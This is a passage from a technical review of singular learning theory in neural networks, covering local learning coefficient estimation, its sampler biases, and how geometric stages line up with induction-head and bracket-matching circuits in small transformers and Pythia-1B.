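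Murfet told AXRP that this step has no rigorous justification, and that researchers use it to suggest predictions they can test. Levine calls the link between the Bayesian theory and the solutions gradient descent selects "a central open question".

One reason to expect a link is that adding the right kind of noise to gradient descent turns it into a Bayesian sampler. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that this sampler differs from ordinary training only in its noise. The sampler adds independent noise at each step, while the noise in ordinary training comes from the random choice of batches. However, the sampler matches the posterior only after running long enough to settle, and training may end well before that.

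*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that there is little reason in advance to expect local search methods such as gradient descent to prefer degenerate solutions. A posterior can also shift its weight between two distant regions without passing through the region between them, but gradient descent must move in small steps, so the better solution may exist long before training can reach it.

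The experimental evidence is suggestive but limited. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that small autoencoders went through rapid transitions under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images. This would make sense if noisier training favoured degenerate solutions, but they did not compare the trained networks with an actual posterior.

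The analogy is also the basis of developmental interpretability, a research programme that specialists in singular learning theory and AI alignment started in 2023. They hoped that much of a network's internal structure forms in phase transitions of the kind Watanabe's theory describes. Researchers could then use geometric measurements to decide when and where to look for new structure, and developers might eventually stop a training run while a dangerous capability was forming. The founders also hoped to connect circuits directly to changes in the geometry.

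Many people came to use "developmental interpretability" for any study of how a network's internal structure develops. In 2025 Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation, called this broad field "interpretability-over-time" and proposed a narrower meaning for developmental interpretability: modelling gradient descent as an idealised Bayesian process, using singular learning theory to derive predictions and measuring tools, and applying both to real training runs. Under this definition, the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues belong only to the broad field.

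### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can measure the volume of low-loss weights in a real network directly, because there are far too many dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when the weights wander randomly around $w^*$. The wandering follows a localised version of the posterior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

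The factor $n\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and $\gamma$ is the strength of a tether that keeps the weights close to $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the sampled weights} - \text{loss at } w^*\big).$$

This works because, when the tether is weak, random wandering along a quadratic direction raises the average loss by $1/(2n\beta)$, however steep the direction is, and wandering along a quartic direction raises it by $1/(4n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the contributions those directions make to the true LLC.

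Researchers draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss for a random batch of data, pulls them slightly back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. For their two-layer language model of about 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Computing the whole curve took about 200 hours on one GPU.

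Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million weights. No exact values are known for ResNet18 or transformers, so for these Lau and colleagues relied only on comparisons between similar networks.

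### Turning the curve into stages

In the Bayesian picture, the posterior stays at one solution for a while and then moves quickly to another. The LLC should therefore be steady while the posterior stays put and change when it moves. Hoogland and colleagues mark a stage boundary at each plateau in the LLC curve and treat the rise or fall between two plateaus as a stage. The LLC can plateau while the loss is still falling.

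The procedure is automatic once the researchers have chosen its settings. They smooth the curve, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and look for where the slope is zero, which makes peaks and troughs easy to find. Where the curve only flattens before continuing in the same direction, the slope may never quite reach zero, so they also accept points where the size of the slope reaches a local minimum below a threshold.

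Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the threshold, and the choice between ordinary and logarithmic time. Still, the main boundaries were stable across five training runs of the language model with different random starts. The first four stages appeared in every run, and the last one split further in three of them. This makes it unlikely that the boundaries are random noise, but a systematic error in the estimator could also repeat in every run.

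### Checkpoints on a slope

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. In the three-number model, for example, the long loss plateau occurs near a saddle point. Researchers can still compute $\hat\lambda$ at any checkpoint, but what it measures away from a local minimum is less clear.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a plain slope with no curvature at all. If the gradient is $g$, the estimator gives

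$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

The result is negative because the sampled weights drift downhill and reach a lower loss than the checkpoint's. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats a negative estimate as evidence that the starting point was not a minimum. But a slope can also lower the estimate while leaving it positive, so a positive estimate does not confirm that the starting point was a minimum.

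The effect could be large enough to distort the LLC curve that Hoogland and colleagues measured for the language model. They used $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, so on Cai's slope a gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by 4.7. Over some of their stages, the LLC changed by less than 2. Whether slopes did distort the curve depends on how large the gradients were and how much the surrounding landscape curved.

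Hoogland and colleagues report that, to their surprise, the estimates are stable throughout training as long as the tether is strong enough. They speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current weights are at a critical point. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids the problem by instead measuring the volume of nearby weights whose *predictions* stay close to the network's own. This volume is meaningful anywhere in the landscape, and measuring it requires no tether.

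### How the settings change the estimate

A strong tether has a cost of its own. For a single weight with loss $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, the localised posterior is a bell curve and a perfect sampler would give

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \cdot \frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

The true LLC is 1/2 for every positive $h$. With the settings used for the language model, the estimate is 0.48 when $h=100$ but only 0.09 when $h=1$, where the tether rather than the loss limits how far the weight can move. So the estimate depends partly on curvature, even though the true LLC does not. Keeping the settings fixed throughout training does not remove this problem, because the curvature can change as the network learns.

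The temperature raises a similar difficulty. In theory $n\beta$ should equal $n/\log n$, which is about 72,000 for a million data points. The sampler becomes unstable at such a high value unless its steps are very small, so Hoogland and colleagues replaced $n$ with the batch size of 100, which gives 21.7. An LLC estimate of 20 then means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.92 nats above the checkpoint's. The LLC is defined in the limit where this difference goes to zero, so the estimator describes the landscape at a much coarser scale than the definition does.

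Researchers usually choose the sampler's settings by trial. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) tried many combinations on a few checkpoints and looked for a range where the estimate stopped depending on the step size. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) kept the network fixed and changed only the sampler. The estimated LLC varied log-linearly with the strength of the tether, so the paper recommends comparing only estimates made with identical settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) uses a similar sampler and leaves the best way to tune it to future work.

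### Testing the samplers

Even with good settings, there is no proof that SGLD samples correctly from a network's posterior. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the existing proofs assume the gradient does not grow too quickly as the weights move away from a minimum. That assumption is false for linear networks with more than one layer, and probably for many other degenerate models.

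They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks, at points whose exact LLCs they could calculate. Plain SGLD's average estimate was close to correct only at step sizes where many of its runs also failed. It consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate points, although it was accurate at more typical ones. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings and ranked the points more accurately, but it overestimated the LLC at the typical points.

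Hoogland and colleagues made the language model's LLC curve with plain SGLD. If the same bias occurs in transformers, the LLC may fall less than the curve shows whenever the network moves to a more degenerate region. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both samplers on single attention heads in a four-layer transformer. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves and failed obviously when its steps were too large, while plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong values without warning.

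Another way to check an LLC estimate is to compare it with something easier to measure. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia language models more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. If the LLC measures complexity, models with a higher LLC should need finer rounding, and they did in models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Over much of training, the relationship was almost exactly linear.

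This is good evidence that the estimates follow something real, but weak evidence about stage boundaries. Both quantities generally rose during training, which would produce a strong correlation even if their smaller changes did not match. In the models with more than 70 million weights, the LLC also rose smoothly over the checkpoints studied, so there may be no plateaus for the stage rule to identify.

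Cai's experiments show that the choice of estimator can change the shape of the curve. Cai estimated degeneracy from the variance of the sampled losses, which does not require knowing the loss at a minimum, although a slope still affects the result. The random choice of batches adds to this variance. In five small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, this noise made up about 78% of the measured variance at epoch 40. Without a correction, the curve was lower at epoch 100 than at epoch 40 in all five networks. After Cai subtracted the noise, every curve fell to a low point in the middle of training and then rose. Under the rule that Hoogland and colleagues use, such a low point would mark a stage boundary.

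## Do the two accounts mark the same moments in one training run?

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024, revised 2025), Hoogland and colleagues followed the LLC and the attention heads of one language model through the same training run, so the two timelines can be compared. The scores for induction heads rose during a single geometric stage, but the rest of the circuit began to form earlier and kept developing across stage boundaries.

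### Five stages in a small language model

The model is a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in each layer and about 3.4 million weights. It was trained on text from the Pile for 50,000 steps, each using 100 passages of 1,024 tokens. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the usual number for this tokeniser, so many ordinary words are split into several tokens, such as "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux".

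The rule for finding plateaus in the LLC curve gave four boundaries within the run, and so five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned | What happened to the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which | Nothing reported |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Token positions and common short sequences | Future induction heads began to read from layer 1 |
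| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | No separate ability reported | Previous-token scores rose |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Predicting repeated text from the context | Prefix-matching scores rose, and previous-token scores kept rising |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing found | Nothing found |

To identify what the model learned in LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with bigram statistics, which record how often one token follows another in the training data. The predictions came closest to these statistics at the end of LM1, when they were about 0.3 nats from the best possible score. They then moved away, as expected if the model had started to use earlier tokens as well as the current one.

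At the same boundary, the model began to use token positions. Zeroing the part of the network that encodes position barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. During LM2 the model also became much better at finishing common sequences of three or four tokens, which requires knowing their order.

The induction heads appeared in LM4. The prefix-matching scores of two layer-2 heads rose, and the in-context-learning score fell, which means the model was making better use of long contexts. Like the models of Olsson and colleagues, it also got better at finishing "Dursley" after the name had appeared once. LM4 ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens of training, earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion token window in those models.

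The match in LM4 is better evidence than those in LM1 and LM2. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes that might explain each stage. With so many possible measures, they would probably have found something to fit almost any set of boundaries. But circuit analysts had defined the prefix-matching score two years earlier, without reference to the LLC, so nobody could have chosen it to suit the curve.

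The search found no significant change in LM5, although the loss fell by nearly as much as in LM4, over about four times as many steps. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues later used measurements on individual heads to find a structure in the same model that the original analysis had missed. This structure, for counting spaces and line breaks, began to appear during LM2 and LM3.

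### Where the timelines come apart

The circuit started to form long before LM4. For an induction head to work, its keys have to read from the directions of the residual stream that the previous-token head writes to. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a way to measure this from the weights alone, called a K-composition score:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}.$$

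Here $W_{QK}$ is the matching matrix of the later head, $W_{OV}$ is the copying matrix of the earlier head, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. The score is high when the later head reads what the earlier head writes.

The scores for the two future induction heads began to rise near the start of LM2, more than 7,000 steps before LM4. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. That may be slightly too strong, because they also report a small rise in previous-token attention during LM2. At first, the future induction heads also composed with layer-1 heads outside the circuit, and those scores fell only in later stages. The early rise therefore shows that layer 2 had started to use layer 1, but not that the induction circuit had its final connections.

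This early start is close to the stage boundary at step 900. But the model also began to use token positions then, and a single LLC curve for the whole network cannot separate the two changes. The curve alone would therefore give no reason to connect step 900 with induction.

The previous-token heads fit the stages less well. The 2024 version described boundaries as the moments when structures finish forming and assigned these heads to LM3, but their scores kept rising through LM4. The circuit account gives a reason to expect this. Previous-token attention becomes more useful once an induction head starts using its output, so training should keep strengthening it.

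The boundaries are also approximate. Wang, Baker and colleagues place the ends of LM3 and LM4 at steps 9,000 and 17,500 for the same model, 500 steps later than Hoogland and colleagues. That difference is small relative to the length of LM4, but it is a quarter of the length of LM3.

### The unexplained fall in LM3

The LLC fell in LM3 while the network was building the first half of a new circuit. A falling LLC would normally mean that the network was becoming simpler. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may involve interaction between heads. In *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanied the first version, they wrote that the fall "remains mysterious".

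Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific conjecture in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Around LM3, the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model, probably because heads in different layers are beginning to work together on more complex patterns. This may displace some of the simpler patterns that individual heads had learned. If the heads lost simple patterns faster than they stored complex ones, the LLC would fall. Measurements on single heads are broadly consistent with displacement, but they do not show that it caused the whole network's LLC to fall.

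Forming an induction circuit cannot be the only cause of such falls. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form the standard two-layer circuit, and its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. By step 900 it had learned bigrams and was starting to use position. The two-layer model had reached the same stage by then, but its LLC rose throughout this period. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why the LLC moved in opposite directions in the two models.

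The fall may also be a measurement error. It is only 1.57, against a net rise of about 58 over the whole run. On the plain slope that Cai analysed, with the sampler settings used for this model, the estimate would fall by that much if the squared length of the gradient grew by only 0.33. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* notes that gradients in realistic models never come close to vanishing and calls the use of the LLC at such points "a slight sleight of hand". The fall appeared in all five training runs, but an effect of the slope could also appear in all five.

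If the fall is real, it does not fit the Bayesian theory well. The model at step 8,500 had both a lower loss and a lower LLC than the model at step 6,500, so both leading terms of its free energy are lower for any amount of data, and there is no trade-off between them that could shift during training. Hoogland and colleagues similarly argue that, when two solutions have equal loss, an ideal Bayesian learner should not have settled on the less degenerate one to begin with. They suggest that a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent may explain the discrepancy.

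The loss falls and the LLC rises during LM4, as expected, but the theory predicts the switch too early. If we take the changes in the table at face value, the better fit outweighs the added complexity when $0.40n > 8.62\log n$, or from about $n = 100$. The model had already seen 850,000 passages when LM4 began. This calculation is rough because neither checkpoint is a true minimum and the LLC estimates are uncertain. But for the switch to come as late as LM4, the LLC would have had to rise by about 25,000 instead of 8.62. The two leading terms can predict which solution should eventually be favored, but they do not explain why the network took so long to reach it.

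### One event or several?

Olsson and colleagues described the formation of induction heads as a single phase change. In the run that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the number of events depends on the measure used. The in-context-learning score has one main drop, in LM4. The attention scores show two overlapping changes, the first in the previous-token heads. The composition scores change over a much longer period, beginning near step 900.

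In the 2024 version, the researchers also looked for stages using the model's outputs instead of the shape of the loss. They recorded the outputs on a fixed set of texts at each checkpoint and used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the outputs varied most, which covered 78% of the variation. They then plotted the model's path through this three-dimensional space and looked for sharp turns.

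They found two such turns, one at about 7,000 steps, near the start of LM3, and one at about 17,700 steps, near the end of LM4. The turns therefore roughly enclose the period when the circuit's attention heads took on their roles. The researchers found no turn at the boundary between LM3 and LM4, so judged by its outputs, the model went through a single long episode there. Random walks can also produce curved paths, so they counted a turn only if it appeared at the same time in every two-dimensional view of the path. The published version omits this analysis.

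Dividing that episode into two stages therefore depends largely on the small dip in the LLC. The rule places one boundary at step 6,500, where the curve peaks, and another at step 8,500, where it reaches a low point. If a better estimator turned the dip into a flat stretch, the same rule might place only one boundary there. The boundaries on either side would remain, but previous-token heads could no longer be assigned neatly to one stage and induction heads to the next.

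Circuit analysis does not produce a single event either. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, several induction heads contributed additively to one drop in the loss. The two induction heads in the model of Hoogland and colleagues also became useful for in-context learning at different times, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found, although the LLC curve shows only one rise in LM4. (Anyone comparing the papers should know that the 2024 version numbers these heads 7 and 8 of layer 2, while the later papers count from zero and call them 1:6 and 1:7.)

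The "induction transition" is best understood as overlapping changes that add up to one large change in behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to be large enough to appear as separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. This would explain why LM4 matches the overall rise in induction well, while the LLC curve shows no separate sign of the circuit's early wiring or of the second induction head.

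### A model with a possible reason for the fall

The LLC also fell during the training of Hoogland and colleagues' linear-regression transformer, which has about 52,000 weights. Each sequence contains up to eight input-output pairs related by a rule that changes from sequence to sequence, and the model has to predict each output from the pairs before it. This run also had five stages.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
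|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to predict zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples in the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse at unusually large inputs, and normalisation weights began to collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spread to earlier layers |
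| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.56 | Nothing found |

The falls in LR3 and LR4 are much larger than the one in LM3, and the normalisation layer before the final output step could plausibly explain them. This layer multiplies each of the 64 numbers in the residual stream by a trainable weight and adds a trainable bias. In LR3 and LR4, many of these weights shrank to zero. If the weight and bias for a number are both zero, the output step receives zero in its place, so the output weights that multiply it can take any value without affecting the loss.

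A weight that stops mattering in this way can lower the LLC by up to 1/2, so the total fall of 56.4 would need at least 113 such weights. Only 64 weights in the output step affect the prediction, too few to explain the whole fall. But in LR4 the collapse also reached the normalisation layer before the first attention block, where each of the 64 numbers feeds 192 attention weights. The collapse of just one of those numbers could in principle account for the rest of the fall.

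This is closer to a link between the two accounts than anything in the language model, because it starts from a change in particular weights and derives the direction of the change in the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues present it as a conjecture that may explain part of the fall. The argument strictly requires the weights to be exactly zero, and other parts of the network were simplifying at the same time. For example, some attention heads settled into fixed patterns that did not depend on the content of the input. The researchers did not use weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero, so the collapse must have come from training on the task itself.

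### Repeat runs and a comparison with curvature

The five repeat runs of the language model tested whether the stages recur, but they were a weaker test of whether the stages match the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues show only the loss and LLC curves for these runs, and the head scores come from a single run. With only one run and a few boundaries on a long timeline, some matches could easily occur by chance. A stronger test would compare the step at which prefix matching rises with the start of LM4 in each run. If the two shifted together across runs, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

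Lau and colleagues trained ten copies of the same architecture and found that the LLC at the end of training hardly varied between them. This is reassuring about the estimator, but it does not test the boundaries, because they measured the LLC only once in each run.

When Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian's curvature in the regression model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions, so they differed in more than sensitivity. Both rose in the first half of LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both then fell in the first part of LR3, until the curvature began to rise again near step 120,000. They report no such comparison for the language model, so their results don't show whether ordinary curvature would have marked the formation of induction heads just as well.

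### From "drives" to "and"

Hoogland and colleagues changed how strongly they connected the loss landscape to stagewise development as they revised their work. The same group, credited as Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, presented the language-model results at a workshop as *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*. The second version of the full paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. When *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025, "Drives" had become "and", and the abstract described the results as "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked.

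The weaker title fits the evidence better, because none of the experiments changed the landscape's degeneracy to see whether the circuit would form at a different time. The published version leaves the search for a causal connection to future work.

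## Does the geometry pick out the parts of the circuit?

The LLC curves in the previous section describe a whole network, so they can show that it changed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but not which heads were responsible. Researchers have since measured the loss landscape around one component at a time. In Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model, these measurements separated the induction heads from the other heads. In a model about 300 times larger, the geometry mostly followed a trend that all the components shared.

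### The LLC of a single head

Wang and colleagues estimated a refined LLC for each of the 16 heads in the two-layer model. They froze all the other weights and let the sampler move only the head's own, so the estimate reflects how much freedom that head has on its own. They could also calculate the loss on a different kind of data, such as code, to find out how much the head's weights matter for that data.

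The refined LLCs of the heads do not add up to the LLC of the network. For example, the loss $(u+v)^2$ has an LLC of 1/2. If we freeze $v$, the loss is quadratic in $u$, so the refined LLC of $u$ is also 1/2, and the same goes for $v$. The refined LLCs sum to 1 because freezing one weight prevents it from cancelling a change in the other.

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads by what they do, so that they could compare the geometry with these groups. They replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 predictions that this worsened most, and looked for patterns in them. Besides the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, they found two heads in the first layer that attend to the previous token, 0:1 and 0:4, and one that attends to the current token, 0:5. The other eleven mostly help to predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps.

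The refined LLC curves of the heads were similar at the start of training and then diverged, and heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves. The researchers ran four clustering algorithms on the curves, without including any information about what the heads do. In layer 1, the algorithms consistently separated the two induction heads from the other six. The chance of picking that pair at random from the eight heads is 1 in 28.

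In layer 0, the clusters matched the head types less closely. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads, and these types separated only with more clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual clustering scores did not work well with only eight curves per layer. The layer 0 result therefore depends partly on a choice by people who knew what the heads did.

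The final values also make sense if the LLC measures complexity. In layer 1, the induction heads and bracket-matching heads, whose behaviour can be described by a short rule, had low values. The heads that had memorised more multigrams had higher values.

Some of the same structure appears in simpler measurements. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, distinguished 1:7 from the other layer 1 heads, but its values for 1:6 looked much like those for a multigram head. Ablation scores over training gave a similar result. At the end of training, all three methods ranked the heads in nearly the same order, at least when the ablation replaced a head's output with its output on another input, so the refined LLC's advantage is mainly in the shape of its curves over time.

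Wang and colleagues trained the model three more times from different random starts. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly grouped the heads correctly in the others, although in one run a previous-token head was grouped with the current-token head. Two of the four runs produced only one induction head and one previous-token head. In some runs the LLC of the whole network did not fall during the period corresponding to LM3. Hoogland and colleagues had seen that fall in all five of their runs, so the fall is less regular than their results suggested, or more sensitive to the sampler's settings, which differed slightly between the two studies. But the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run.

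### Two induction heads that differ on code

Wang and colleagues found that heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same refined LLC on general text at the end of training. They then measured it on code from GitHub. Because code repeats variable names and syntax, they expected the values to rise for the induction heads and fall for heads specialised in ordinary phrases. Both happened, but the value for 1:6 was also well above the value for 1:7.

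This led them to predict that head 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. They checked by ablating each head and reading the predictions that worsened most. The predictions that depended on 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters. The prefix-matching score uses random tokens, so it probably would not have revealed this difference.

The curves on code also matched the order in which the two heads became useful in the ablations. The curve for 1:7 turned and peaked several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6. The refined LLC can therefore recover some of the detail that the whole-network curve does not show, though this example comes from one pair of heads in one training run.

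### A circuit that the geometry helped to find

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit they had not known about. To test their conjecture that cooperation between layers displaces simple patterns around LM3, they needed to measure how much each head's weights mattered for those patterns only.

They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only the simpler patterns, and used its predictions in place of real text to calculate the refined LLC. Early in training, each head's curve on this simplified data resembled its curve on real text. The two curves began to separate around LM3, and separated most in a group that included the layer 0 multigram heads. This was surprising because ablation suggested that these heads predicted multigrams throughout training.

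One possible explanation was that the layer 0 heads had started to pass information to layer 1 instead of predicting tokens directly. Head 1:5, which specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks, made it possible to test this. At step 8,500, head 0:7 in layer 0 was responsible for different patterns, such as the endings of words like "transformation". At the end of training, ablating 0:7 damaged the same kinds of prediction that 1:5 specialises in.

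The researchers tested the connection with path patching, which removes one component's influence on another while leaving its other effects unchanged. They replaced the outputs of the layer 0 multigram heads with their averages, recorded what head 1:5 then produced, and inserted that output into a normal run of the model. On sentences with nested brackets, this intervention began to raise the loss at about the point in training where they had predicted the change of role. On sentences without nesting, it also raised the loss during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training.

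The weights gave further evidence that layer 1 was increasingly reading from layer 0 during LM4, since the composition scores between the two layers' multigram heads rose together. Some tasks also moved between layers. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to finish phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training head 1:0 did so instead.

This is stronger evidence for the geometric account than the clustering is, because the researchers used the measurement to decide where to look and then supported their hypothesis with an intervention. However, the path patching tested only the connection into 1:5, and the researchers needed a lot of manual inspection to get from a gap between two curves to a hypothesis about a circuit. Their result also complicates the reading of LM4 as the induction stage, since a second two-layer circuit was developing during the same stage.

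### How a head responds to a change in the data

With the refined LLC, a researcher must choose which data to try. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured each head's response to many kinds of data at once and looked for patterns in the results. They called the response a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

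Suppose we replace a small share $h$ of the training text with text of another kind, such as legal documents. The local posterior around the network's weights shifts slightly, and so does the average of $\phi_C$, the rise in loss when only the weights of component $C$ vary. The susceptibility is the rate of this shift:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C,\,\Delta L).$$

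The angle brackets denote an average over the posterior, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. The second expression makes the method practical because we can estimate it by sampling weights around the existing network and measuring how the two quantities vary together, without retraining the network or sampling from a shifted posterior. The average of $\phi_C$ is closely related to the refined LLC, so a susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a component's refined LLC changes as the data change.

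The new text can be as small as one token in one context. A negative susceptibility then means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, as we would expect if the head helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this expression. A positive susceptibility means that such changes tend to make the token more likely, which they call suppression. But they subtract each head's average over all tokens, so a positive value in their analysis may mean only that the head matters less for this token than it does on average.

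Baker and colleagues calculated these values in the same two-layer model for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. For each layer, they made a table with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of columns that accounts for the most variation, then the combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on.

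| Component | Share of variation, layer 0 | Share of variation, layer 1 | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Where words begin and end |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction patterns against word endings |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, among others |

The first component was nearly the same for every head. The second separated five heads from the remaining eleven. The five were the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, and the current-token head 0:5, which Wang and colleagues had also assigned to the induction circuit. The circuit's heads tended to express induction patterns and suppress word endings, and the other heads tended to do the reverse. The induction circuit appeared in the second component in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined.

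The second component accounts for only a tiny share of the total variation because the first accounts for nearly all of it. Of the remainder, the second accounts for about 39% in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. The result also repeats across runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident.

Part of the pattern follows from the method, however. Principal components must be orthogonal, and the first gives all the heads similar weights, so the second has to give some heads positive weights and others negative ones. The evidence is therefore which heads get which sign, not the split itself. The forced split also makes "suppression" by the other heads harder to interpret.

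The analysis does not show how the circuit's heads are connected either. Baker and colleagues analysed the two layers separately, so their results group heads that respond to similar data without showing that one head reads another's output. The evidence for that connection came from composition scores and ablations. For individual tokens, the susceptibilities had very little correlation with the rise in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the method provides new information, but it also means that their results agree with the circuit account about groups of heads and not about the heads' effects on particular predictions.

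Wang, Baker and colleagues extended the approach in *Embryology of a Language Model* by measuring the same model's susceptibilities throughout training to track how the induction circuit formed. Susceptibilities also suggest which data to add or remove to strengthen a circuit, so a causal test would be possible.

### A harder test in a billion-weight model

The researchers who measured the geometry of the two-layer model already knew where its induction circuit was. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Then they measured the geometry of all 144 of the model's components (128 heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 published checkpoints.

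The circuit closes brackets and is unrelated to induction. Pythia-1B reads a string of nested brackets of four types and, wherever a closing bracket comes next, has to choose the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. It learns this gradually and only partly. At the end of training, its top prediction was right 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

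To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues zeroed each component in turn. They also restored components one by one to a damaged network until it had recovered 80% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. They then used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. Some encode the current token, others record which brackets are open, and later ones read the required bracket type from that record and turn it into a prediction. Removing the directions that encode the record from the components that write it reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

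The usual LLC sampler failed at this scale. With standard settings, it moved the weights by about three times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, and most of the LLC estimates were negative. A tether strong enough to prevent this outweighed the loss, so the samples reflected little except the tether. Standard LLC estimates for models of this size may therefore not describe the landscape immediately around the weights. Ji and colleagues instead calculated the Fisher information of each component directly and checked it against small random changes to the weights that barely affected the predictions.

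They summarised the Fisher information in two ways. The Fisher trace adds up the curvatures $\mu_i$ in all directions. The direction count is

$$\frac12\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1+s\mu_i},$$

where a larger $s$ means a weaker tether relative to the loss. This is the LLC estimate that a perfect sampler would give on a purely quadratic landscape, where each strongly curved direction adds about 1/2.

The trace and the count can behave very differently. Suppose one component has a single direction with curvature 1, and another has 100 directions with curvature 0.01. Their traces are equal, but at $s = 10^6$, the value used for the main results, the first component's count is about 0.5 and the second's is about 50. If every curvature doubles, both traces double but the counts hardly change.

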